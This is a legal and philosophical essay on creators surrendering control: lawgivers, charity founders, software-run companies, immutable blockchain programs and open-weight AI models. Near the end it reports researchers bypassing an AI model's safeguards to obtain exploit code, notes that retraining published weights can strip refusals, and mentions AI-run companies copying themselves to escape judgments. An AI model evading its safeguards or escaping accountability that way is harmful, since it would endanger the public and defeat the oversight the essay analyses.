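Parents influence what their children want, but they cannot specify a child's motives before birth, or try out a thousand versions and keep the best. Engineers come much closer to doing this, because they choose what a system's training rewards and can test the system before release. They cannot predict everything a learning system will do, but they bear more responsibility than parents do when its motives are faulty. The moral entanglement that Goetze describes is therefore stronger for engineers in this respect. An engineer's mistake also spreads further, since every copy of a system can have the same faulty motive.

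Unlike parents, designers face the temptation to make a creation that never asks for anything. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a conscious probe designed to want to dive into the Sun. They argue that makers should instead give an AI with human-like moral standing a proper sense of its own worth and the freedom to question the values they gave it. This would be better for the AI but could make its behaviour harder to predict, so the makers' duty to it would again compete with their duty to protect the public.

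Other people also help to raise a child. Teachers, doctors, relatives and neighbours notice problems that the parents miss, and police and courts deal with the child if it later breaks the law. Parents can step back because these people remain. The retinal implant users had no such help when their manufacturer stopped answering the telephone, and only one company may understand a new kind of robot. Children are also too weak at first to do much damage, and they usually gain judgement as they gain strength, though not always at the same rate, whereas a delivery robot has its full weight and speed on its first day.

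People become legal adults at a fixed age, without having to prove they are safe. Britain lowered the age of majority from 21 to 18 in 1970, and nobody had to show that eighteen-year-olds had become less dangerous. A fixed age works reasonably well because societies have long experience of how people turn out, and because the law can hold new adults responsible. Testing each person's character before granting them independence would also be unjust, since adults have a right to run their own lives. Britain does, however, require people of any age to pass a test before they drive alone.

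None of these reasons supports releasing a manufacturer from responsibility for a robot once the robot is eighteen years old. People have little experience of how a learning machine behaves after eighteen years without maintenance, and the law cannot hold the machine liable for what it does. If the machine has no moral standing, testing it for longer does it no injustice. A time limit on claims, such as the eighteen-year limit for small aircraft, is not evidence that the machine can operate safely without its maker.

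## Founders and the institutions they leave

People who found states, charities or companies usually expect these institutions to continue without them. Some have left early because they thought staying would do harm.

### Lawgivers who left on purpose

Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta, gave up power twice. In Plutarch's *Life of Lycurgus*, he inherits the throne from his brother, then learns that the widow is pregnant. He declares that the kingdom belongs to the child if it is a boy, and governs only as guardian. Later, after reforming the state, he makes the Spartans swear to keep his laws until he returns from the oracle at Delphi. The oracle approves the laws. Lycurgus sends its answer home and starves himself to death so that the oath never expires.

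Solon reformed the laws of Athens in the 590s BC. According to Plutarch's *Life of Solon*, so many Athenians asked him to explain or change his laws that he used his ownership of a ship as an excuse to travel. He obtained leave for ten years and hoped that they would get used to the laws in that time. Herodotus adds that the Athenians had sworn to keep the laws for ten years and could not repeal them without him.

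If Solon had stayed in Athens to interpret and correct his laws, each answer he gave his visitors would have been a new ruling, and he would have governed the city instead of the laws. Jean-Jacques Rousseau turned this into a principle in *The Social Contract* (1762). His ideal lawgiver drafts a nation's laws but holds no power under them, and only the people can enact them. Otherwise, Rousseau argued, the lawgiver's private aims would corrupt the laws. His warning example is Rome's decemvirs, ten men who both wrote laws and governed. According to Roman tradition, they refused to leave office when their term ended, and it took a revolt to remove them.

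This is a good reason for a founder to give up control over corrections, but not to prevent them altogether, as Lycurgus did. Herodotus put the number of Spartan citizens at about 8,000 in 480 BC. About 150 years later, Aristotle put it below 1,000. He partly blamed a rule that took citizenship from men too poor to contribute to the communal meals. Historians still argue about the causes of the decline, but a city will struggle to correct its laws if its citizens consider them sacred.

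By leaving Athens, Solon made sure that he would not become its tyrant, but he also gave up the power to stop someone else from becoming one. He was back in the city when Peisistratus made himself tyrant, and he protested without success.

Lawgivers leave so that citizens can govern themselves. A robot manufacturer cannot justify closing its monitoring team in the same way, because delivery robots have no claim to self-government.

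### Jefferson, Madison and the power to amend

In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote from Paris to James Madison, one of the main drafters of the new American constitution. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he asked whether one generation has the right to bind another. He thought it self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living" (*Extract from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*). Usufruct is the right to use property and enjoy what it produces without owning it. Jefferson wrote that the dead have no powers or rights over the earth.

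He then calculated how long a law could fairly last. Using French mortality tables, he found that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. After that, most of the people who could have agreed to a law would be gone. He rounded the figure to 19 years and concluded that every debt, law and constitution should expire by then.

Madison replied in February 1790 that the living inherit benefits as well as burdens. The Journal of the American Revolution's *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (2025) quotes his argument that the improvements made by the dead "form a charge against the living". A debt incurred to repel an invader, for example, also protects people not yet born, and 19 years might be too short to repay it. Because property rights depend on laws, Madison also feared that people would fight over which laws to renew as the deadline approached, and that property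 would lose value. He thought that people tacitly assent to a law when they live under it without repealing it. According to History News Network, he also thought that requiring explicit assent every 19 years could undermine civil society.

Madison's point about benefits shows that the living may owe something for what they inherit, but not that they must keep every rule that came with it. His point about disruption is stronger and applies to any institution people rely on.

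Jefferson considered a compromise in which laws continue until someone repeals them, but he objected that factions, bribery and unequal representation make repeal harder than it looks. Automatic expiration would also shift the burden of winning a vote from a law's opponents to its supporters.

An amendment procedure lets founders leave an institution without continuing to rule it or fixing its rules forever. They give the power to correct it to people who will be there when something goes wrong. How much power they hand over depends on how hard the procedure is to use. Under Article V of the American constitution, Congress can propose an amendment by a two-thirds vote of both houses, and three-quarters of the states must then ratify it. Thirteen of the fifty states can therefore block any amendment, and the thirteen smallest contain less than 5% of the population. An amendment on congressional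 pay that Madison proposed in 1789 did not come into force until 1992.

Founders can also forbid changes to particular rules. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Lycurgus forbade changes to any of his laws. The case for an unamendable rule is strongest when, as in Germany, the rule protects people's ability to correct everything else.

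### What charitable founders keep

English law let the founders of charities keep some authority over them without running them. Someone who founded a college or hospital had the right of "visitation", which meant inspecting it, settling its internal disputes and correcting abuses. The founder could give this right to someone else, and otherwise it passed to the founder's heirs. Whoever held the right was called the visitor, and had to apply the founder's written rules and could not take back the money the founder had given. In *Philips v Bury* (1694), the House of Lords held that the courts could not review a visitor's decision to remove the head of an Oxford college.

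Visitation was important in the American case *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819). A royal charter of 1769 had put the college under twelve trustees, who chose their own successors. In 1816, New Hampshire's legislature renamed the college a university, raised the number of trustees to twenty-one and added a board of overseers. The old trustees sued William Woodward, a former college officer who had sided with the state, to recover the college's seal and records.

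The Supreme Court held that Dartmouth College was a private charity, that its charter had given the trustees the power of visitation (the right to inspect and correct the college), and that the state could not alter the charter without their consent. If the state had founded the college, it could have claimed that right itself. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that the corporation would distribute the donors' money as they would have done "had they been immortal". The ruling protected the college from politicians, but it also left the trustees to inspect themselves. Justice Joseph Story pointed out that a state could reserve a right to amend a charter when granting it, and many states began to do so.

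If a charity's purpose becomes impossible or impracticable, courts can change it under a doctrine called *cy près*, from the French for "as near". Francis Jackson, an American abolitionist who died in 1861, left money to build public opposition to slavery. The United States then abolished slavery, and in *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867) a Massachusetts court applied the money to educating former slaves.

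The doctrine has limits. Beryl Buck left oil shares worth roughly $10 million for charitable use in Marin County, one of the richest counties in California. The shares turned out to be worth several hundred million dollars, and the foundation managing the money asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby. In 1986 a court refused because the money could still be spent in Marin. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, now also lets courts change a purpose that has become wasteful.

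A modern donor has fewer rights than the old founders did. The Herzog Foundation paid for nursing scholarships at the University of Bridgeport, which then closed its nursing school. In 1997 the Connecticut Supreme Court held that the foundation could not sue, because it had not reserved the right to do so when it made the gift. The state's attorney general normally enforces the terms of such gifts, but may have few staff to check on charities. The Uniform Trust Code lets someone who creates a charitable trust sue to enforce it, but an ordinary gift to a university may not count as a trust.

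Donors to a university can protect themselves by writing conditions into the gift. They can require regular reports, reserve a right to sue, or provide that the money goes to another charity if the university breaks its promise. Without such terms, donors who dislike how the institution has developed generally cannot change the gift's purpose or take the money back.

### Why the law usually releases founders

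A patient injured in a hospital sues the hospital, not the family that endowed it a century ago. The hospital is a legal person, so it can owe duties and pay compensation from its own assets or insurance. Its managers can explain what happened and change the procedure that caused the injury. If they refuse, a court or regulator can order them to act, and sometimes replace them.

A founder can leave because the institution takes over the founder's duties, much as a grown child takes over responsibility from their parents. But an institution can do this from its first day if the founder gives it enough money and competent people to run it.

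A founder's release from liability has exceptions. Someone who signs a contract for a company that does not yet exist usually remains bound by it unless the other party agrees to a substitution, in line with the rules on transferring debts. Founders also remain liable for their own carelessness. In rare cases, a court may make a company's owners pay its debts if they deliberately underfunded it and used it to cheat creditors.

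### A company without members

Since 2014, the American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a founder could put software in charge of a company and then resign. The method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, an American form of business whose owners are called members. Members are not normally liable for the company's debts, and they can organise it almost however they like through a private contract called an operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

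1. The founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The company adopts an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a particular software system decides.
3. The founder transfers the system's hardware and any intellectual property rights in it to the company.
4. The founder resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

The company could still own property, sign contracts and go to court, with the software making its decisions. The software would not have to be intelligent and might only buy and sell online storage. But it would need a way to hire a lawyer, because a court can rule against a company that does not respond to a lawsuit. Bayern suggests the founder could arrange for one in advance.

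The founder's resignation is the controversial step. Under a model law that more than twenty states have used, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change or remove. He points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019) that New York's law allows 180 days or any other period the agreement sets.

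Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, objects that New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so a company without members is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same law expressly allows a company to have no members for a time. This convincingly answers the argument from definitions, but a rule that lets a company survive while it looks for a new member does not clearly allow it to operate without one indefinitely.

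Scherer also thinks courts would reject the result as absurd. Bayern answers with the example of a robot whose company buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot is behind the purchase and sue. It is hard to say what wrong they have suffered, or who should get the house if the court dissolves the company. This is a good reason not to undo the sale, but a court could let the sale stand and still appoint someone to close the company. Bayern notes that closing a company can take years and that software might direct even that process.

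If courts required a company to have members, a founder could create two companies, make each a member of the other and resign from both. Alternatively, the founder could recruit 1,000 scattered strangers as members, require 990 of them to approve any change and pay 20 to vote against everything. At most 980 could then vote in favour, so no change could pass. Jefferson complained that repeal was difficult in practice, and this founder would have deliberately made amendment impossible.

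If one state allowed companies controlled by software, they could operate in other states too, because American states generally accept the internal rules of companies formed elsewhere. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki feared that criminals would use these companies, since the threat of prison does not deter software. LoPucki warned that the survival of the human race might depend on rejecting Bayern's premises.

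Bayern points out that the state could still regulate, sue or dissolve the company. But releasing a founder is normally justified partly because other people remain who can carry out a court's orders. If a company has no members and no human managers, a court can seize its money, but there may be nobody who can obey an order to explain an accident or correct the software. Founders should therefore remain answerable for how they designed the software and the agreement. LLC law already allows this, because it protects members from the company's debts but not from claims over their own negligence.

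### Laws on AI and company control

Four American states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood or make similar declarations, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*. Tennessee's governor signed its law in April 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026*, 2026). The sponsor of a similar Oklahoma bill wanted to ensure that companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", according to Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*.

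These laws would probably not stop Bayern's method, because the company is the legal person in his scheme and the software needs no rights of its own. *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws* describes an Ohio bill that comes closer, since it would stop AI from acting as a manager or owning property. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises such laws for having no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing new scientific evidence. Jefferson would have made the same complaint, although legislatures can repeal these laws by an ordinary vote.

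Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 companies are registered, is considering a draft bill that would let an AI agent manage a new kind of company in a supervised trial lasting up to 24 months. Under the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), the founder could not simply resign, because another Delaware company would have to remain the AI company's sole member, prove that both companies had enough capital and be able to shut the agent down.

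The founding company would also have to plan its exit before starting. If the business creates duties that outlast the trial, the founding company would have to keep performing them or arrange for someone else to do so. The draft does not make clear whether such an arrangement would release the founding company from those duties (a transfer) or leave it responsible for them (a delegation). The exit rules deal mainly with the AI company's business partners, so a passer-by injured by the company's robot would have to rely mainly on ordinary liability law.

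Bayern had set aside the question of how a court could find fraud if no human intended it. The draft answers it by presuming that an AI agent intended its own acts and any consequences that a sensible person would have foreseen. This could help a victim prove a case against the AI company, but the company would still need enough money to pay the victim.

Supporters say the new legal form would give victims somebody to sue. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, call it "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Both have an interest in the plan, since John Nay runs an AI company and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. Two researchers warn that an AI-run company could escape accountability by copying itself, as Markovic (2026) reports in *AI-run companies could copy themselves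 to dodge the law*. The same software might then keep trading through another company after a judgment against the first.

The public would also learn little about the trial, because the draft bill exempts many company submissions from Delaware's freedom of information law. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that legislators had still not introduced the bill by 19 November. It also notes that several states already recognise businesses governed through blockchain software.

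In May 2026, Argentina's President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill to create a category of company for businesses run by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Such a company could have no shareholders. But even the most autonomous version would need a human representative to sign documents and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*. That liability might cover an unpaid bill for the company's first computers, but it is unclear whether it would cover an injury the company causes ten years later.

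## Software that its authors cannot stop

Programmers can make a program unchangeable by putting it on a blockchain and giving up the key that lets them alter it. This is more reliable than the method of Lycurgus, who had the Spartans swear to keep his laws until he returned and then never came home. The programmers withdraw by giving up their power to intervene, often deliberately and before the program has hurt anyone.

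### How a program becomes unchangeable

A blockchain is a record of transactions that thousands of independent computers maintain together. The first, Bitcoin, records who owns which coins. Ethereum, which opened in 2015, also stores programs called smart contracts. Each has its own address on the blockchain and can receive, hold and pay out ether, Ethereum's currency. Despite the name, a smart contract need not be an agreement between people. When someone sends it money or a request, the computers on the network all run its code and record the same result.

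A smart contract is less autonomous than a delivery robot, because it follows fixed rules and acts only when someone prompts it. But it is much harder to stop. Thousands of computers run the program, and unplugging one does not stop the others.

Nobody can normally edit a smart contract's code after uploading it, so authors must plan ahead if they want to change it later. A common method uses two contracts. Users send requests to the first, which forwards them to the second, which contains the working code. The first contract also stores the address of an owner, who can point it to a new version of the code. To surrender this power, the authors replace the owner's address with one that nobody has a key for. Willett (2024) wrote for a US appeals court in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a case about such software, that after this step "no one can reclaim control over it".

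Authors give up control of their software mainly so that users need not trust them. Anyone who can change the code of a program that holds other people's money can rewrite it to take the money, and so can a thief who steals the key that authorizes changes. Authors may also hope to escape liability for a program they cannot change, much as a manufacturer might under the EU's product liability directive. However, nobody can then repair a mistake in the program. Some authors compromise by requiring several people to approve each change, by delaying changes for a few days so that users can leave first, or by keeping only the power to pause the program.

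### The DAO and the theft that Ethereum reversed

The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation") was an investment fund run by code, most of which was written by Slock.it, a German start-up. In the spring of 2016, thousands of people put in ether worth about $150 million. They were to vote on which projects to fund, and the code would then pay out the money. Slock.it had no key that could change the fund's code. Under the fund's terms, the code prevailed over any conflicting description of the fund.

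The flaw was that when an investor withdrew money, the contract paid first and reduced the investor's balance afterwards. But the investor could be another program, written to request the money again as soon as a payment arrived. Suppose this program had put in 100 ether. The contract paid out 100 and, before it could set the balance to zero, received a second request, read a balance of 100 and paid again. After twenty payments the program would have 2,000 ether, 1,900 of which belonged to other people. Reducing the balance before paying would have prevented this.

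Programmers had discussed this kind of flaw publicly before the theft, and a repair was ready. But the authors could install it only if the investors voted for it, and a vote took at least two weeks. On 17 June 2016 somebody began to drain the fund. The thief took ether worth roughly $60 million when all ether was worth about $1.5 billion, according to Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026).

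The fund's rules locked the stolen ether in an offshoot of the fund for about four weeks before the thief could spend it. Ethereum's developers used that time to write a new version of the network's software with a single exception to its usual rules. On 20 July the new software moved the ether out of The DAO and its offshoots and into a new contract, from which investors could reclaim their money.

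The developers could not force anyone to install this version. Each person running an Ethereum computer had to choose, and most accepted it. But the developers influenced that choice by writing and recommending the new version, and by setting the most popular program for running Ethereum to accept the change unless its user objected. They chose that default after an informal poll in which 87% of the votes, weighted by ether, favoured the change, though the voters held only a small share of all ether.

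Opponents said the reversal broke the fund's basic promise that the code alone would decide who got the money. Their concern grew because some of the influential people lobbying for the reversal had invested in The DAO themselves, Fortune (2016) reported. Some opponents continued to run the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, in which the thief kept the ether. By September 2016 its coins were worth $119 million in total, and the thief reportedly still had about 5% of them.

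An anonymous letter, supposedly from the thief, argued that the code permitted the withdrawals and that the ether lawfully belonged to the thief. This fits the wording of The DAO's terms, but few investors can have thought they were agreeing to let a stranger empty the fund. The promise that nobody would rewrite Ethereum's record mattered more to users who had never invested in The DAO. They had relied on that promise, and the developers rewrote the record to rescue other people's investment. These users could stay with the old version, but most businesses had moved to the new one.

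The loss claim, that a creator who has withdrawn no longer controls the system, is therefore less certain than it looks. Ethereum's developers had no formal power over The DAO but still recovered its money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission also looked beyond formal power in a 2017 report. The commission brought no charges, but it concluded that The DAO had sold securities, partly because investors relied on the efforts of Slock.it and the people it had chosen to vet proposals.

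Influence of this kind is unreliable, though. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed a contract on which hundreds of digital wallets depended, making more than 500,000 ether inaccessible. Parity, the company that had written the wallets, also made one of the main programs for running Ethereum, and one of its founders had co-founded Ethereum. Parity proposed another exception to release the ether, but most votes in a 2018 poll went against the proposal, and the network did not adopt it. It is reasonable to expect authors in this position to warn people, write a repair and argue for it, but they cannot promise that the network will adopt it.

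### What Tornado Cash's developers gave up

Every ether payment is public, so anyone who learns which address belongs to a person can follow that person's spending. In 2019, a group of developers put Tornado Cash on Ethereum to prevent this. A user paid a fixed sum, such as 100 ether, into a smart contract called a pool and received a secret key. The user could later use the key to withdraw the same amount to a different address. If only one person used the pool, an observer could easily match the deposit with the withdrawal. With five users, each withdrawal could belong to any of them, and with thousands, withdrawals became very difficult to trace.

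At first, the developers could change the pools. In 2020 they held what they called a "trusted setup ceremony", in which more than 1,100 people each contributed secret random data to the system's cryptography so that nobody could forge a withdrawal. The developers then gave up their power over the pools, and at least twenty contracts became permanently unchangeable.

The developers kept some ties to the system. A user who withdraws to a new address has no ether there to pay the network's fee, and sending some from an old address would reveal the link between the two. Independent operators called relayers solved this by paying the fee and keeping part of the withdrawal. A separate contract, which could be changed, listed the relayers. For most withdrawals through a relayer, it also collected a fee for people who held a token called TORN and had registered to vote on the project's optional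 features. The developers had received a share of these tokens. According to prosecutors, they also continued to run the website through which most people used the pools.

| Part of Tornado Cash | What it did | Who could change it in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Pools | Held deposits and paid them out | Nobody |
| Register of relayers | Listed relayers and collected fees | Voting TORN holders |
| Relayers | Paid network fees for users | Their own operators |
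| Website | Gave people an easy way to use the pools | The developers, according to prosecutors |

### Can a government sanction code that nobody owns?

Some users of Tornado Cash had good reasons for secrecy. Tyler Almeida, for example, used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. The Lazarus Group, hackers linked to North Korea, also used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, including its unchangeable pools. Americans could no longer legally use them, and anyone with money in them had to apply for a licence to withdraw it.

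Almeida and five other users sued, and in November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them. The law lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. The court held that property must be something a person can own, and that owning it includes at least some power to exclude others. The pools did not qualify because nobody could exclude anyone from them.

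The Treasury argued that the pools were still contracts or services, both of which its regulations count as property. A lower court had compared them to a vending machine, which offers a contract to anyone who puts in a coin. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, unplug it or take it away. The pools had nobody on the other side of the transaction to make an agreement. They were not services either, because a service involves human effort and the pools were only tools.

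The developers' surrender of control was therefore decisive, but only on the question of what the Treasury could block. The court did not need to decide whether the developers had done anything wrong, and it took no position on whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that the government could sanction. It also distinguished the unchangeable contracts from the changeable ones, which the developers could disconnect. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

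The court admitted that its reading leaves some harmful technology beyond the reach of sanctions, and said that Congress would have to change the law. This gap is less serious than it sounds, because sanctions could not stop the pools from running, and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money when users who obeyed the law could not.

### The prosecution of Roman Storm

American prosecutors had meanwhile charged two of Tornado Cash's developers, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, over their actions as well as the code they had written. The prosecutors alleged that the two knew criminals were using Tornado Cash and continued to run and profit from the business around it. In 2022 the developers had added a filter to the website to block addresses on the sanctions list, but a thief could evade it by first moving the money to a new address.

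Storm's lawyers argued that he never held users' money and could not stop the pools. Anyone with enough technical skill could also reach the pools without the website. This is a good argument that stricter filtering on the site would have prevented little harm, but a weaker defence of the decision to keep running it, since a person who knowingly helps a thief isn't excused just because the thief could have managed alone.

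The trial judge, Katherine Polk Failla, refused to dismiss the charges in 2024. She held that a business can meet the legal definition of transmitting money without controlling the money. In August 2025 a jury in New York convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. Despite its name, the charge at trial concerned moving money that Storm knew came from crime, not the lack of a licence. The jurors could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to break sanctions.

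Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on the other two charges. The Justice Department had moved partly towards his position two weeks after the verdict, when a senior official said it would not bring new charges of this kind over software that is truly decentralised and gives nobody but the users custody and control of their money.

The verdict does not show how jurors would have judged the code alone, because they heard about the pools, the website, the relayers and the tokens together, and juries do not give reasons. A developer who had uploaded the pools in 2019, given up control in 2020 and done nothing since would have been a much harder case for them.

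### Do Bitcoin's developers owe its owners anything?

An English case raised the question of whether developers must use their influence to undo harm they had not caused, whereas the prosecution of Storm was about harm that developers had allegedly helped to cause. Tulip Trading, a company registered in the Seychelles, said that hackers had taken the keys to about 111,000 bitcoin, worth billions of pounds. It sued developers of four Bitcoin networks and asked for a change to the software that would let it move the coins without the keys.

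Tulip mainly argued that the developers owed it a fiduciary duty, the loyalty that a trustee owes to the people whose property is in the trust. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2022 without a trial. In the *Tulip v Van Der Laan* judgment (2023), three Court of Appeal judges reversed that decision and let the claim go ahead. They decided only that Tulip had a realistic argument that the duty existed.

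The argument that developers owe fiduciary duties to coin owners is based on what developers already do. They decide which changes enter the official software, and an owner who finds a fault has to rely on them to repair it. According to Harbottle & Lewis' *High Court claim involving claimed Bitcoin creator*, the court ruled that developers arguably make discretionary decisions for other people about property entrusted to them. The law often imposes fiduciary duties on people in that position. Those duties could require developers to act, for example by writing code that moves an owner's coins to safety.

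The developers replied that they were a loose group of volunteers who could not make anyone install their software. If they wrote the change, the network might ignore it or split in two, as Ethereum did. Lord Justice Birss thought a trial was needed to establish who controlled Bitcoin. He wrote that there was much to be said for Tulip's argument if decentralised governance "really is a myth" (quoted in Clifford Chance, *Is the decentralised governance of Bitcoin really a myth?*, 2023).

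New Law Journal (2023) reported lawyers' warnings that anyone who contributed to open-source code, even unpaid, could owe duties to all its users and face billion-dollar claims from strangers. The warning has some force, but it goes further than Tulip's argument, which depended on continuing power over other people's property. Someone who once corrected a line of code and left has no such power.

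Conflict between owners is a more serious difficulty. Moving coins for one claimant takes them from whoever holds the keys, who may be the rightful owner. Developers cannot be loyal to both, and volunteers have no good way to find out who is lying. In The DAO's case, everyone could at least see where the ether had come from. A duty to make a change after a court has settled who owns the coins would be easier to defend than a duty to investigate every claim, although developers still could not guarantee that the network would accept the change.

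Birss referred to what developers might owe "while acting as developers", which suggests that they could end such a duty by leaving. The High Court judge had doubted that owners could expect developers to stay and keep supplying updates. But if developers could resign on the day a claim arrived, the duty would protect nobody. English trust law already deals with this problem. In *Head v Gould* (1898), the court accepted that retired trustees can be liable for a later breach of trust if they left in order to make it possible, but not merely because their leaving made it easier.

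No court ruled on Tulip's claim. Craig Wright, the Australian computer scientist behind the company, also said he was Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unknown inventor. In March 2024 the High Court found in a separate case that he was not. Tulip withdrew its claim the next month, and its opponents obtained costs on the more generous "indemnity" basis, according to Law360's *Craig Wright's Tulip Trading discontinues High Court of England and Wales claim* (2024).

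### An excuse, a fault or neither?

In the American rulings, giving up control mattered only as far as it affected what the particular law required, and the courts treated it as neither an excuse nor a fault in itself. It put the pools beyond the Treasury's reach because the sanctions law depends on ownership, but Storm still had to stand trial because the money-transmitting law, as Failla read it, does not depend on control. By the same approach, Tulip's claim would have failed if the developers had truly had no power to help, without any judge needing to call that an excuse.

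A Dutch court came closer to treating the surrender of control as a fault. In May 2024 it convicted a third Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. Pertsev argued that he could not have stopped criminals from using the pools. The court answered that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built in a way to do so. This is tracing, because the court looked back to a time when he did have a choice. It convicted him for more than giving up control, finding that he had helped design a tool that hid the origin of money and put no obstacle in the way of criminals, and that he knew the risk. Pertsev appealed.

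The Dutch reasoning is persuasive for a mixer, because its developers could expect from the first day that thieves would want it. It would be too harsh on developers who gave up their key to a savings program so that nobody could steal the deposits, if a criminal later used the program in a way they had no reason to expect. *Head v Gould* makes a similar distinction, based on what the trustees had in mind when they left. None of these courts has yet judged developers who gave up all their power before any harm occurred and then kept no website, tokens or other part in the business.

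## AI models whose weights have been published

A developer can give up control of an AI model by publishing its weights, the billions of numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and run a copy of the model, using a description of how the numbers fit together. The developer cannot change or recall these copies. The people who download them can change them freely, whereas nobody can change Tornado Cash's pools.

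### What publication hands over

Many AI models run only on computers that the developer controls. Users send requests over the internet and receive only the replies. The developer can record requests, refuse some of them, close an account or quickly replace the model.

Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer seeing the requests. They can also give copies to other people and train the model further, perhaps to improve its Welsh or to make it answer requests that the developer trained it to refuse.

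Some safeguards are not in a model's weights. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers of protection around one of the company's models, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests, uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to monitor each conversation and block anything that looks harmful, and analyses past use for patterns of misuse. If Anthropic published the weights, only the first of these protections would go with them, and further training could undo it. Anthropic could publish the classifiers too, but someone who wanted dangerous answers would not run them.

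A developer can attach a licence that forbids harmful uses. To enforce it, the developer would have to learn of the breach, identify the person responsible and sue them, probably after the harm had happened.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave a small group of organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, so they could find and fix security flaws. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, including its own foreign employees.

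Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the same day as the order. It had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter required Anthropic to have an export licence for the two models, and that the department can impose this requirement on a single company by confidential letter.

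Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), former White House AI adviser David Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the technique narrow and the flaws minor. It also reported, with an obvious interest in the result, that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

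During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the department's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". A second letter, on 30 June, stated that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

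A single letter to Anthropic could withdraw the models everywhere because, as Rozenshtein points out, the weights had never left the company's servers. A similar order could not have recalled Kimi K2.7. A government might make a developer stop offering the download, or make websites in its own country remove the files. But the developer has no connection to copies on other people's computers, and each copy can supply more. Reddie notes that nobody can practically contain open-weight models once they are public. American export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, so the government might lack the legal power as well as the practical means.

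Users can also be cut off when a developer keeps control of a model. In this episode, hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks because of a confidential letter about a disputed flaw. The order's legal basis was uncertain. The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether answering a foreigner's question "exports" a model whose weights the foreigner never sees. A business running an open-weight model on its own computers would have kept access to it throughout.

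### Five duties after publication

Once the weights are public, the developer can still perform some of its duties, but seldom completely.

| Duty | What the developer can still do | What could replace the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Study public reports, modified versions and new methods of attack | Testing before release and tools that trace harmful copies to their source |
| Report incidents | Report everything it learns | A public reporting channel, and reports from companies that use the model |
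| Warn | Publish warnings, though it may not know who has a copy | A mailing list for downloaders and direct warnings to likely targets |
| Correct | Publish a repaired version, but not install it | Staged release, so that more faults appear while it can still repair every copy |
| Stop | Close its own service and end its own downloads | A stricter test before release and help for defenders |

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the loss of usage records affects monitoring most. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to evade its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model has no such data on copies that people run privately. It can read research papers and online forums, and ask companies that offer the model commercially what they have noticed. It will probably learn far more this way about careless users than about criminals, who have no reason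 to describe what they do. The developer also cannot report incidents it never hears about.

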